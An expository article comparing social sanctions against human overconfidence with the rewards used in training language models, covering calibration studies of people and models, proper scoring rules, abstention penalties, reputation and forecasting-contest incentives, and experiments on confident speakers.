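# Social sanctions against overconfidence and their counterparts in training language models

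## Overconfidence in people and in language models

Overconfidence means being right less often than one's confidence implies. People who confidently state falsehoods tend to face consequences. Listeners stop trusting a speaker whose confident claims keep proving false. A court can hold someone liable for the harm a false statement caused. Peer reviewers can make a scientist weaken or withdraw a claim before publication. A forecaster who publishes probabilities builds a track record that anyone can score against what happened.

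A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, faces none of these four sanctions directly. Training shapes its behavior, and in much of that training a number called the reward determines which habits grow stronger. Whether the reward can do for a model what the sanctions do for people depends partly on how well the sanctions work on people.

### Three errors under one name

Psychologists long used the word "overconfidence" for different mistakes. Moore and Healy distinguished three of them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). A student overestimates her performance if she thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three. She overplaces herself if she believes her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. The third mistake, overprecision, is excessive certainty that one knows the truth. The usual test for overprecision asks people for a range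 that has a 90% chance of containing a number such as the length of the Nile, and their ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but rank themselves below others, and the reverse happens on easy tasks. Moore and Healy attribute this to poor information rather than vanity. Someone who expected to score 5 out of 10 and has only a vague sense of how the quiz went will sensibly guess between 5 and the true score. That guess will be too high if the true score is 2 and too low if it is 9. People know even less about how others did, so their guesses about others stay closer to 5. Some of the overconfidence seen on hard tests comes from poor information about oneself, so a sanction improves people's estimates only if it also gives them feedback.

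### Calibration in 100 claims

Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right, calibrated speaker | Right, overconfident speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 21 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 65 |

Both speakers average 78% confidence. The second is right 65% of the time, and so is overconfident by 13 percentage points. This average difference can mislead, because too much confidence on some claims cancels out too little on others. Researchers therefore also report expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, weighted by the number of claims at each level. Here it is also 13 points, because the second speaker's confidence exceeds their accuracy at every level.

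The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The calibrated speaker scores 0.14 and the overconfident speaker scores 0.24. Saying "50%" for every claim would score 0.25, so the overconfident speaker's probabilities are barely better than that.

A speaker can also be perfectly calibrated without helping listeners tell right claims from wrong ones, for example by attaching 65% confidence to every claim and being right 65% of the time. A separate measure, AUROC, captures how well confidence distinguishes the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 meaning chance.

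### How a model gets its confidence

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's parameters are then adjusted to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, grows without limit as that probability nears zero. Pretraining therefore penalizes misplaced certainty about text, and only indirectly about facts.

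A pretrained language model continues documents, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. In reinforcement learning from human ratings, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters like an assured tone, answers with that tone receive higher rewards.

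In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, a program replaces the raters. It compares a mathematical result with the answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a correct answer the model derived, and "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a wrong answer. Many benchmarks score answers the same way.

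GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a common way of using such rewards to change the model. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an adjusted reward of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce the right answers and less likely to produce the wrong ones. If all eight answers earn the same reward, they don't change the model.

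Many training runs include a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, based on a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of the model that entered this stage of training. This discourages bizarre text that happens to score well. It also preserves the starting model's habits of confidence, good or bad, so a new reward for honest confidence has to counteract the penalty.

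The later stages do seem to damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six openly available models before and after the training that made them assistants, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, and expected calibration error rose by 13.1. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The assistants had been through several kinds of training, so the damage can't be attributed specifically to human ratings.

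### People and models on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, put the same questions to people and language models. They chained facts from Wikidata, a public database, into yes/no questions whose answers were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. They checked the questions by hand for ambiguity and kept 2,000 for the comparison. Five models answered all 2,000. The main human sample was 545 people recruited online, who each answered ten questions and stated the probability that each answer was right.

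The people had money at stake. For a question picked at random, a computer drew a number between 0 and 1. If the number was below the participant's stated confidence, the participant won a prize only if the answer was right. Otherwise, the participant won the prize with a probability equal to the number drawn. Participants who overstated their confidence risked betting on their answer when the lottery offered better odds, so they had the best chance of winning if they reported their confidence honestly. The proper scoring rules in the next section also reward honest reporting most.

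| | Right | Stated confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 62% | 95% | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 35% | 95% | 60 |

*Gaps come from unrounded figures.*

GPT-3.5 and o1 stated nearly the same confidence, although one was right more than twice as often as the other. The human average makes people look somewhat better calibrated than they were, because their errors in opposite directions partly cancel. People were right 81% of the time when they said they were certain and 54% of the time when they gave 50% confidence. Still, they used the whole scale, and roughly a third or more of their answers were at 50%.

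People could be paid less for misstating their confidence, while the models were only instructed to estimate theirs. The table therefore compares people under a sanction with models under none, and it cannot show how much of the difference between them is due to the sanction.

The results are less lopsided on other tasks. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, had 502 people and two chatbots predict the results of American football games. People were slightly underconfident, expecting to get 58.7% right and getting 60.6%. ChatGPT expected 67.1% and got 66.4%, while Google's Bard expected 65.7% and got 56.7%. The chatbots' figures are rough because each supplied only nine or ten weekly results.

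People and chatbots differed more sharply when the researchers asked for a second estimate after the task. People typically moved toward their true score, but the chatbots tended not to. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that in a game of identifying sketches, Google's Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4.

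All these models are old. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven somewhat newer ones, from 2024 and 2025, and found that their stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One test asked for a person's age at death and the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence was 34%, but the true chance was 10%. For twenty years, the figures were 81% and 92%. Models built to reason at length before answering did much better on this test, averaging 53.5% confidence against a score of 54.2%.

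*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the human comparison with the models of summer 2026. Nineteen models judged whether portraits from a pool that 1,667 adults had also judged were real. Most models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points. Of those tested in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of 0.1 points between confidence and accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Among the adults, more confident people were more accurate (a correlation of 0.38), but this doesn't show whether they were too confident.

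Language models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on question answering. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers at about 98% confidence, but only about 82% of those were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

The gap was far larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%. It solved nine (10.3%), which is remarkable for open conjectures but far below its forecast. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had forecast 50% for every conjecture. Its forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an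 AUROC of 0.71. Letting the model choose its own problems favors those whose difficulty it underrated, but a calibrated forecaster would have stayed calibrated even on problems selected this way.

So the gap for this family of models was about zero where it was right 93% of the time, 16 or 17 points where it was right about 82% of the time, and 51 points where it succeeded one time in ten. The tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty, and the 51-point gap is for forecasts made before any attempt. But the pattern fits the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), which reports that small models are overconfident on nearly all tasks and large models on hard ones.

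Not every model overestimates its performance. In *AgentTime* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overestimated their own scores on programming tasks by 20 points on average, but the newer Opus 5 mostly underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points.

### What a speaker believes and what a speaker says

All the figures so far rest on stated confidence, which can differ from how confident the speaker actually is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how speakers strengthen a claim to persuade, and soften it to be polite to a superior or to escape blame if it turns out wrong. People also use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. An employee who has learned to add "I might be mistaken" may still be as confident as before.

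Researchers can compare the confidence a language model states with the probabilities it computes internally, a check they cannot run on people. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison in 30 models on 10 tasks and describes stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence. Prompts that encouraged a more confident attitude raised stated confidence but did not make it track the internal probabilities any more closely.

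Roles have a similar effect. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models stated more confidence as experts, but their accuracy was about the same in both roles.

Confidence read from a model's internal probabilities is also an imperfect measure of what it believes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, attributed sometimes to the model and sometimes to the user. Models were 27 points more confident in answers attributed to themselves when they chose from a scale of words, and 16 points more confident when the researchers used the probability of the word "true".

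Internal confidence does appear to govern behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) traces the decision by Google's Gemma 3 27B to abstain from answering a question to internal confidence signals. Those signals distinguished right answers from wrong ones only modestly better than chance.

A sanction could thus change only the confidence a speaker states. If the overconfident speaker in the table of 100 claims responds to criticism by subtracting 13 points from every figure, average confidence equals accuracy and expected calibration error falls from 13 points to 7. But the speaker has learned nothing new, the coin-toss claims are now underconfident, and the figures still rank the claims in the same order.

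## Theory of penalties that make honest confidence pay

The lottery in the Wikidata experiment gave people their best chance of a prize if they reported their confidence honestly. Meteorologists had sought the same property since the 1950s. They developed proper scoring rules to compare forecasts such as "an 80% chance of rain" without tempting forecasters to misstate their confidence. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei explain in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) that a scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by forecasting exactly what they believe.

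### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right, and the speaker states confidence c. The Brier score is then (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, so the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The speaker's stated confidence c does not affect the term p(1 − p), which comes from uncertainty about the answer. The other term, (c − p)², is zero when c equals p and grows as c moves away from p in either direction. Lower Brier scores are better, so the speaker does best in expectation by stating c = p. With p = 0.6, an honest speaker expects a score of 0.24. Claiming 0.9 adds 0.3² = 0.09, which raises the expected score to 0.33.

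The logarithmic score is the other standard choice. Its penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected penalty has slope −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c) in c, which is zero only at c = p, so this score is proper too. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. A speaker who claims certainty and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score.

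A linear penalty can encourage overconfidence. It equals the gap between confidence and outcome, which is 1 − c for a right answer and c for a wrong one. If the speaker has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is p + (1 − 2p)c. For p = 0.6, this is 0.6 − 0.2c, which is lowest at c = 1, so a speaker with a 60% chance of being right does best by claiming certainty.

| Stated confidence when p = 0.6 | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
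|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | **0.24** | **0.67** | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | infinite | **0.40** |

*Expected charges; the best report under each score is in bold.*

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that the linear score is proper for eliciting a forecaster's median rather than a probability. For a yes-or-no outcome, the median is whichever outcome is more likely.

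Proper scores can still rank two dishonest or mistaken speakers differently. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 51%. The Brier score slightly favors the underconfident forecaster, whereas the spherical score, a less common proper rule, favors the overconfident one.

### Charging for wrong answers

Many answers come with no probability attached, and the speaker can only choose whether to answer or say "I don't know". Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best policy for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an unclear case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarizes the rule as abstaining when the expected penalty for classifying exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

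Suppose a quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero when p is greater than the answering threshold, t = λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Answering at p = 0.1 | at p = 0.6 | at p = 0.8 | at p = 0.95 |
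|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

*Expected earnings from answering; abstaining always earns 0.*

When wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. Training a model with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else therefore rewards guessing. A small penalty doesn't always fix this. A blind guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so the penalty must exceed 1/3 before blind guessing scores worse on average than not answering.

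Speakers who know p can use the threshold to decide which claims to make. The two speakers in the previous section, who made 100 claims each, show what happens when a speaker misjudges p. With a penalty of 3, both should make only the claims they hold with more than 75% confidence, so each makes the 50 they hold with 90% or 100% confidence. The calibrated speaker gets 47 right and scores 38 points, while the overconfident speaker gets only 37 right and scores −2. The overconfident speaker would have scored more by staying silent on all 100 claims.

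*Multiple Reject Thresholds* argues that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. The overconfident speaker could similarly drop the claims made with 90% confidence, which were right only 70% of the time, and turn the loss into a gain of 4. But the speaker needs feedback to discover this, and a penalty announced in advance doesn't provide it.

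A single threshold also gives speakers no reason to distinguish between degrees of confidence on the same side of it. With a penalty of 3, a speaker who is 76% sure and one who is 99% sure both just answer.

### From many thresholds to one score

A grader can use the same quiz to learn the speaker's full probability by keeping the penalty secret until the speaker has answered and stated a confidence c. The grader then picks a threshold t at random, with the matching penalty t/(1 − t), and counts the answer if c is above t. Otherwise, the grader treats it as an abstention.

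Entering the quiz is a good bet only when t is below p, so a speaker who states c = p enters exactly the quizzes worth entering. A speaker who claims 0.9 when p is 0.6 also enters the quizzes with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, which are all losing bets. Stating c = p is optimal however the grader weights the thresholds, and it is the only optimal report if every threshold has some weight.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, turn this argument into a formula. Give threshold t a weight w(t) and add up the payoffs for all thresholds up to c. A right answer earns the integral of w(t) from 0 to c, and a wrong answer loses the integral of w(t) × t/(1 − t). Now choose w(t) = 2(1 − t):

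- right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

This score is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. A speaker with probability p = 0.6 of being right who enters the quiz at threshold t expects to earn (p − t)/(1 − t), or 2(p − t) after weighting. Integrating the weighted earnings over thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 gives −0.09, which also matches the expected loss from exaggeration under the Brier score.

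So abstention penalties and confidence scores belong to one family. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models with this combination of correctness and Brier score in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and a later section describes their results. The correctness part matters because a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Under the Brier score alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, an honest speaker whose answer has probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p², so an answer more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward.

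Schervish showed that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of errors weighted by their costs (*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, 2025). Some technical conditions apply, but they rarely matter in practice. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the result to 1966 work by Shuford and co-authors, which Schervish generalized in 1989. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes the converse, that every such mixture is proper. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

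Comparing the weights fairly requires rescaling the quizzes so that right and wrong answers are always 1 point apart, with a right answer earning 1 − t and a wrong one losing t. The Brier score then weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so it suits people who need to know whether something is 99% or 99.9% certain. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes the complaint that the logarithmic score treats giving zero probability to something merely very improbable as "an unforgivable sin".

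*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes weights that penalize overconfidence especially heavily when grading AI agents' predictions of whether they will complete a task. One of its rules gives threshold t a weight proportional to t(1 − t)³, which peaks at t = 0.25. This is meant to punish agents that report a good chance of success on tasks they go on to fail.

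The rule works against overconfidence on long shots. If the weights add up to 1, an agent that states 40% when its true chance is 10% loses 0.088 in expectation, about twice the 0.045 it would lose under equal weights. But an agent whose true chance is 60% loses only 0.007 if it states 90%, and about ten times as much, 0.076, if it states 30%, although both statements are off by 30 points. The rule would suit the model that predicted it would solve 62% of its chosen conjectures and solved 10%, but not a model that is right 82% of the time and states 98%.

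To penalize overstatement more than understatement at every p, the weights must rise with the threshold. In one of several examples from Tan and colleagues, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). With p = 0.6, overstating by 0.3 then lowers the expected score by 0.25, and understating by 0.3 lowers it by 0.08. The best report is still exactly 0.6, so the weights matter only when a speaker or model misses it. Both do miss it, so it is worth choosing deliberately which direction of error to penalize less.

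### Audiences that judge ability

Outside laboratories, an audience such as employers or investors usually judges a forecaster's ability by comparing what the forecaster said with what happened. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers worried about this judgment may copy other managers and ignore their own information.

A version of their model with made-up numbers shows how. Half of all managers are smart, and a smart manager's private information about a project is right 80% of the time. The other managers' information is right only 50% of the time. Nobody knows who is smart, including the managers. A project has a 60% chance of being good. A good project earns $1 million, and a bad one loses $2 million.

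The first manager's information is favorable, which raises the chance of a good project to 74%, and she invests. The second manager sees her invest, but his own information is unfavorable. The two cancel out, leaving the chance at 60% and the expected loss at $200,000. An owner who knew all this would not invest.

The manager cares about looking smart. After the outcome is known, the labor market will estimate a 62% chance that he is smart if his information seems to have been right and a 29% chance if it seems to have been wrong. The project is probably good, so he would rather appear to have had favorable information. If the market reads his choice as a sign of his information, investing gives him an expected reputation of 48% and declining gives him 42%, so he invests. A market that understands this learns nothing from his decision, and his information goes unused.

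Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding also required smart managers to make similar errors, so that disagreeing with a colleague would make both look dumb. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding requires this only in special cases. In the symmetric model used here, the special case is a project with exactly a 50% chance of being good. Their result makes the theory more worrying, because reputation can produce herding under quite ordinary conditions.

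Numerical forecasts have a similar problem, even when the forecaster has no colleague to copy. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%. A forecaster's private analysis points to 4% and is as reliable as the common expectation, so her honest forecast is 3%. If she announced 3%, an audience that took it at face value would infer that her analysis pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would rather appear to have had an analysis that pointed to 3%. She therefore announces 2.5%, which is what an honest forecaster with that analysis would announce.

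Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) make this argument in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. They also show that audiences who expect the shading can correct for it, but forecasters can then no longer communicate everything they know. The wish to look like good forecasters, they write, "turns them into poor forecasters". In the simplest outcome, forecasters report only "high" or "low".

Honesty becomes optimal again in the model if the audience commits beforehand to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors, which in effect means adopting a scoring rule. If the model instead assumes that forecasters know how good they are, they may exaggerate. Better forecasters have reason to depart further from the common expectation, so a bold forecast can signal talent.

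The threat of losing face can therefore raise or lower the confidence people express. It can lead them to understate what they know and stay close to the consensus, or to overstate it, depending on what they know about their own ability and how the audience judges them. For this reason, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) treat reputation and competition in a single framework in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*.

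### Contests with one winner

Competition pushes forecasters toward exaggeration more consistently, at least when they are evenly matched. In the growth example, suppose many equally well-informed forecasters compete and the closest one wins. Forecasts cluster around 2%, so a forecaster who is right about an unusual year shares the prize with fewer rivals. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's solution, forecasters give their private analysis a weight of 0.62 instead of the honest 0.5 and announce about 3.2%. They cite studies in which real forecasts were too far from the common expectation, as the contest theory predicts.

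Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled forecasters who care about beating each other as well as about their own scores. Such forecasters typically exaggerate their stated probabilities toward 0 or 1, so even those with perfectly calibrated beliefs can look overconfident to anyone who takes their forecasts literally.

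In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, Ann thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, Bob thinks 90%, and whoever gets the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report honestly, Ann wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen. By her own estimate, exaggerating raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%, while worsening her expected Brier score by only 0.0225. Bob has a similar reason to report a higher number than Ann.

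Real contestants reason this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to win prize money.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if its rules settle the winner without chance. Their repair is a lottery. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organizer adjusts it according to their scores:

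chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Ann can't affect Bob's score, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score. By her own reckoning, an honest 80% gives her a 50.5% chance of the prize, and claiming 95% reduces it to 49.4%.

Subtraction is essential here. Dividing each score by the total would also produce chances that add up to 1, but the total depends on the outcome, so forecasters could gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe. In GRPO, subtracting the group's average reward is harmless in the same way, but the usual division by the standard deviation may not be, because the standard deviation can differ between outcomes.

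The lottery leaves a lot to luck, as Ann's 50.5% shows. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that honesty may not be optimal in an ordinary contest even with many events, contrary to what organizers often assume. In their example, one forecaster knows the true odds of every event, say 90% for the likelier outcome, and everyone else says 50%. To beat them, the expert needs more than 70% of the likelier outcomes to occur if she says 90%, but only 60% if she says 70%. So the clear leader understates her confidence, while contestants who are far behind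 exaggerate and hope for luck. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they have a chance and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts.

### Conditions behind the results

All of these results assume that somebody finds out what happened. Nobody can score a claim that is too vague to check, and even in the reputation models the audience observes the outcome. Grading errors also matter, because a proper score rewards reporting the chance of being marked right. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, and the grader passes every right answer and a fifth of wrong ones, the best report is 0.68.

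The results for scoring rules and penalties also assume an agent that maximizes its expected score. People who dislike risk may not do this when the score is paid in money, and can shade their reports toward 50% to make the payment more predictable. Using the score to set the chance of winning a single prize avoids this, since everyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of it. Training a language model strengthens whichever sampled reports scored higher than the others, without calculating the best report. A model that almost never states 60% therefore gets little push toward it, even if the reward is proper.

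Finally, someone has to know how much harm an error does. Suppose a wrong answer about a drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, but the grader gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts only 1 for a wrong one. A speaker who is 60% sure will answer, because answering earns 0.2 points on average, but with a penalty that matched the harm it would lose 3. The grader needs to know less about the harm when speakers state probabilities, because listeners can apply their own thresholds. In an example from Loveday and colleagues, a city might cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. An airport could use the same forecast with a different threshold. A speaker who can only answer or abstain has to be told the penalty, and one proposal for testing language models would state it in each question.

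## Laboratory experiments on reputation and accountability

The reputation models in the previous section assume that the audience learns what happened and judges the speaker by it. In experiments, listeners reward confidence before they know whether it is justified. Whether they later withdraw the reward depends a good deal on how the speaker expressed that confidence.

### Status for the overconfident

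Groups often have to decide whom to listen to without knowing who is competent. In 2012 Cameron Anderson and three co-authors argued that overconfidence is so common partly because it earns people status in such groups, meaning respect and influence. In the first three of their six studies, people who overrated themselves relative to others gained higher status, both in groups that had just met and in groups that worked together for longer. The fourth found that overconfident people speak early and with authority, dominate conversations and defer little to others, and that the rest of the group takes this for competence. The last two found that people with a stronger desire for status tended to be more overconfident.

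*Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026) repeated the fifth study as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. The association held up but was modest. People whose desire for status was one standard deviation higher were 0.19 standard deviations more overconfident about how they compared with others (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.28). With a different questionnaire, the difference was 0.31 standard deviations.

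A follow-up experiment put some people in a competitive group and others in a cooperative one. Competition made people want status more, and people who wanted it more were more overconfident, but being in a competitive group had no direct effect on overconfidence. It is therefore unclear whether more competition for status makes people more overconfident.

Overconfidence could still backfire if being found out did people more harm than the added status did them good. In three studies published in 2013, Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore gave participants clear information about how well each person had performed. Overconfident people had higher status before this information was revealed, and afterwards they still had no less than people who had judged themselves accurately. Taken alone, these results would suggest that overconfidence carries no risk to status.

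Other experiments found that people penalized overconfidence. Eyewitnesses who were confident but wrong about one memory became less believable when they testified about other memories. People choosing between job applicants at first preferred those who made strong claims. When they learned that the claims exaggerated a crucial skill, they chose other applicants instead, even though all the applicants were equally skilled.

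### Confidence in words and in manner

In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) noticed that the witnesses and applicants had stated their confidence in words, while the people in Kennedy's studies had mostly shown it through voice and posture.

To test whether this mattered, they asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Each pair's scores would be averaged, and a higher average meant a better chance of winning $50. The two candidates, both played by actors, had supposedly taken a practice round. Half the participants read what the candidates said about it. One was confident that he had done better than the vast majority, and the other thought he had probably scored below average.

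The remaining participants watched 30-second videos instead of reading such claims. In the videos, the candidates talked about where they came from and how many siblings they had. The confident candidate stretched his arms across the neighboring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Everyone chose a partner, learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

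| Version | Confidence shown in | Chose confident candidate before scores | After scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, online (444 people) | words | 68% | 40% |
| | manner | 69% | 67% |
| Men, online, harder task (201) | words | 59% | 36% |
| | manner | 69% | 66% |
| Women, online (311) | words | 69% | 38% |
| | manner | 71% | 66% |
| Men, words read or met in person (256) | words | 60% | 37% |
| | manner | 66% | 65% |

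In the last version, participants in the manner condition interviewed each candidate face to face for a minute, and both candidates turned out to have average scores. A boast in words again lost its advantage, so speakers can be penalized just for falling short of their claims, even if they don't do badly.

Participants also rated how much they wanted each candidate as a partner, on a six-point scale, and these ratings suggest that their choices were not simply a punishment for boasting in words. In the first version, the confident candidate ended at 2.80 if he had boasted and 2.82 if he had only looked confident. His rival's ratings differed much more. The rival who had said he probably did badly stayed at 3.19 after the score proved him right, while the one who had only seemed timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45.

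The women's ratings followed the same pattern. The confident woman ended at 2.89 or 2.87, while her cautious rival's rating barely changed if she had voiced her doubts and fell 0.67 points if she had only looked doubtful. Tenney and colleagues also tested whether the boaster's rating fell further than that of the person with the confident manner. The evidence for this was strong only in the version with live interviews. It was borderline for the men online and absent for the women. Much of the reversal therefore came from listeners giving credit for openly stated doubts that turned out to be justified.

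### Deniable confidence

Speakers may escape punishment for a confident manner, such as a loud voice, because it conveys no particular probability and isn't clearly about any one claim. If the speaker turns out to be wrong, he can say that he was never sure of that answer. Tenney and colleagues call this plausible deniability.

An experiment with 462 people tested this by having both candidates deny, once the low scores were known, that they had ever been confident about the task. Participants rated how credible each reaction was and how much they trusted the candidate. The confident candidate averaged 3.63 out of 6 if he had shown his confidence only in his manner, and 2.33 if he had put it into words.

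People might also just like a confident manner so much that they forgive the errors that follow. To separate the two explanations, the researchers showed all participants the same silent 20-second videos of two men answering questions on a tablet, one nodding and tapping briskly, the other hesitating. Only the supposed task differed. Half the participants believed the men were taking the emotion test, and the other half believed they were rating products online.

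After the low scores came out, the share choosing the confident man fell from 83% to 47% among those who thought they had watched him take the test, but only from 77% to 63% among those who thought he had been rating products. So listeners hold a confident manner against someone when they can tie it to the failure. Even then, they stopped preferring him but did not clearly prefer his rival, since 47% is close to half.

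In the last experiment, the only one without a preregistered plan, 302 students played managers judging two advisers. Each adviser recommended two business decisions in a five-second clip and proved right about one and wrong about the other. The confident adviser had sounded sure of both recommendations, while the cautious adviser had sounded sure of only one.

| What the managers saw | Thought the confident adviser better, before results | After results |
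|---|---|---|
| Video with sound, plus written statements of confidence | 71% | 42% |
| Video with sound | 83% | 45% |
| Silent video | 73% | 56% |

With the sound off, managers couldn't tell which decisions the adviser was confident about. They still thought he had been surer of the decisions than his rival had been (4.91 against 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6), so they had some grounds for blaming him. Yet they rated the two advisers as equally good at the job afterwards. A confident manner had remained an advantage in the earlier experiments, but here the confident adviser only avoided a penalty. The difference between the silent clips and the written statements was also statistically borderline, though the difference between the silent and sound-only clips was much clearer.

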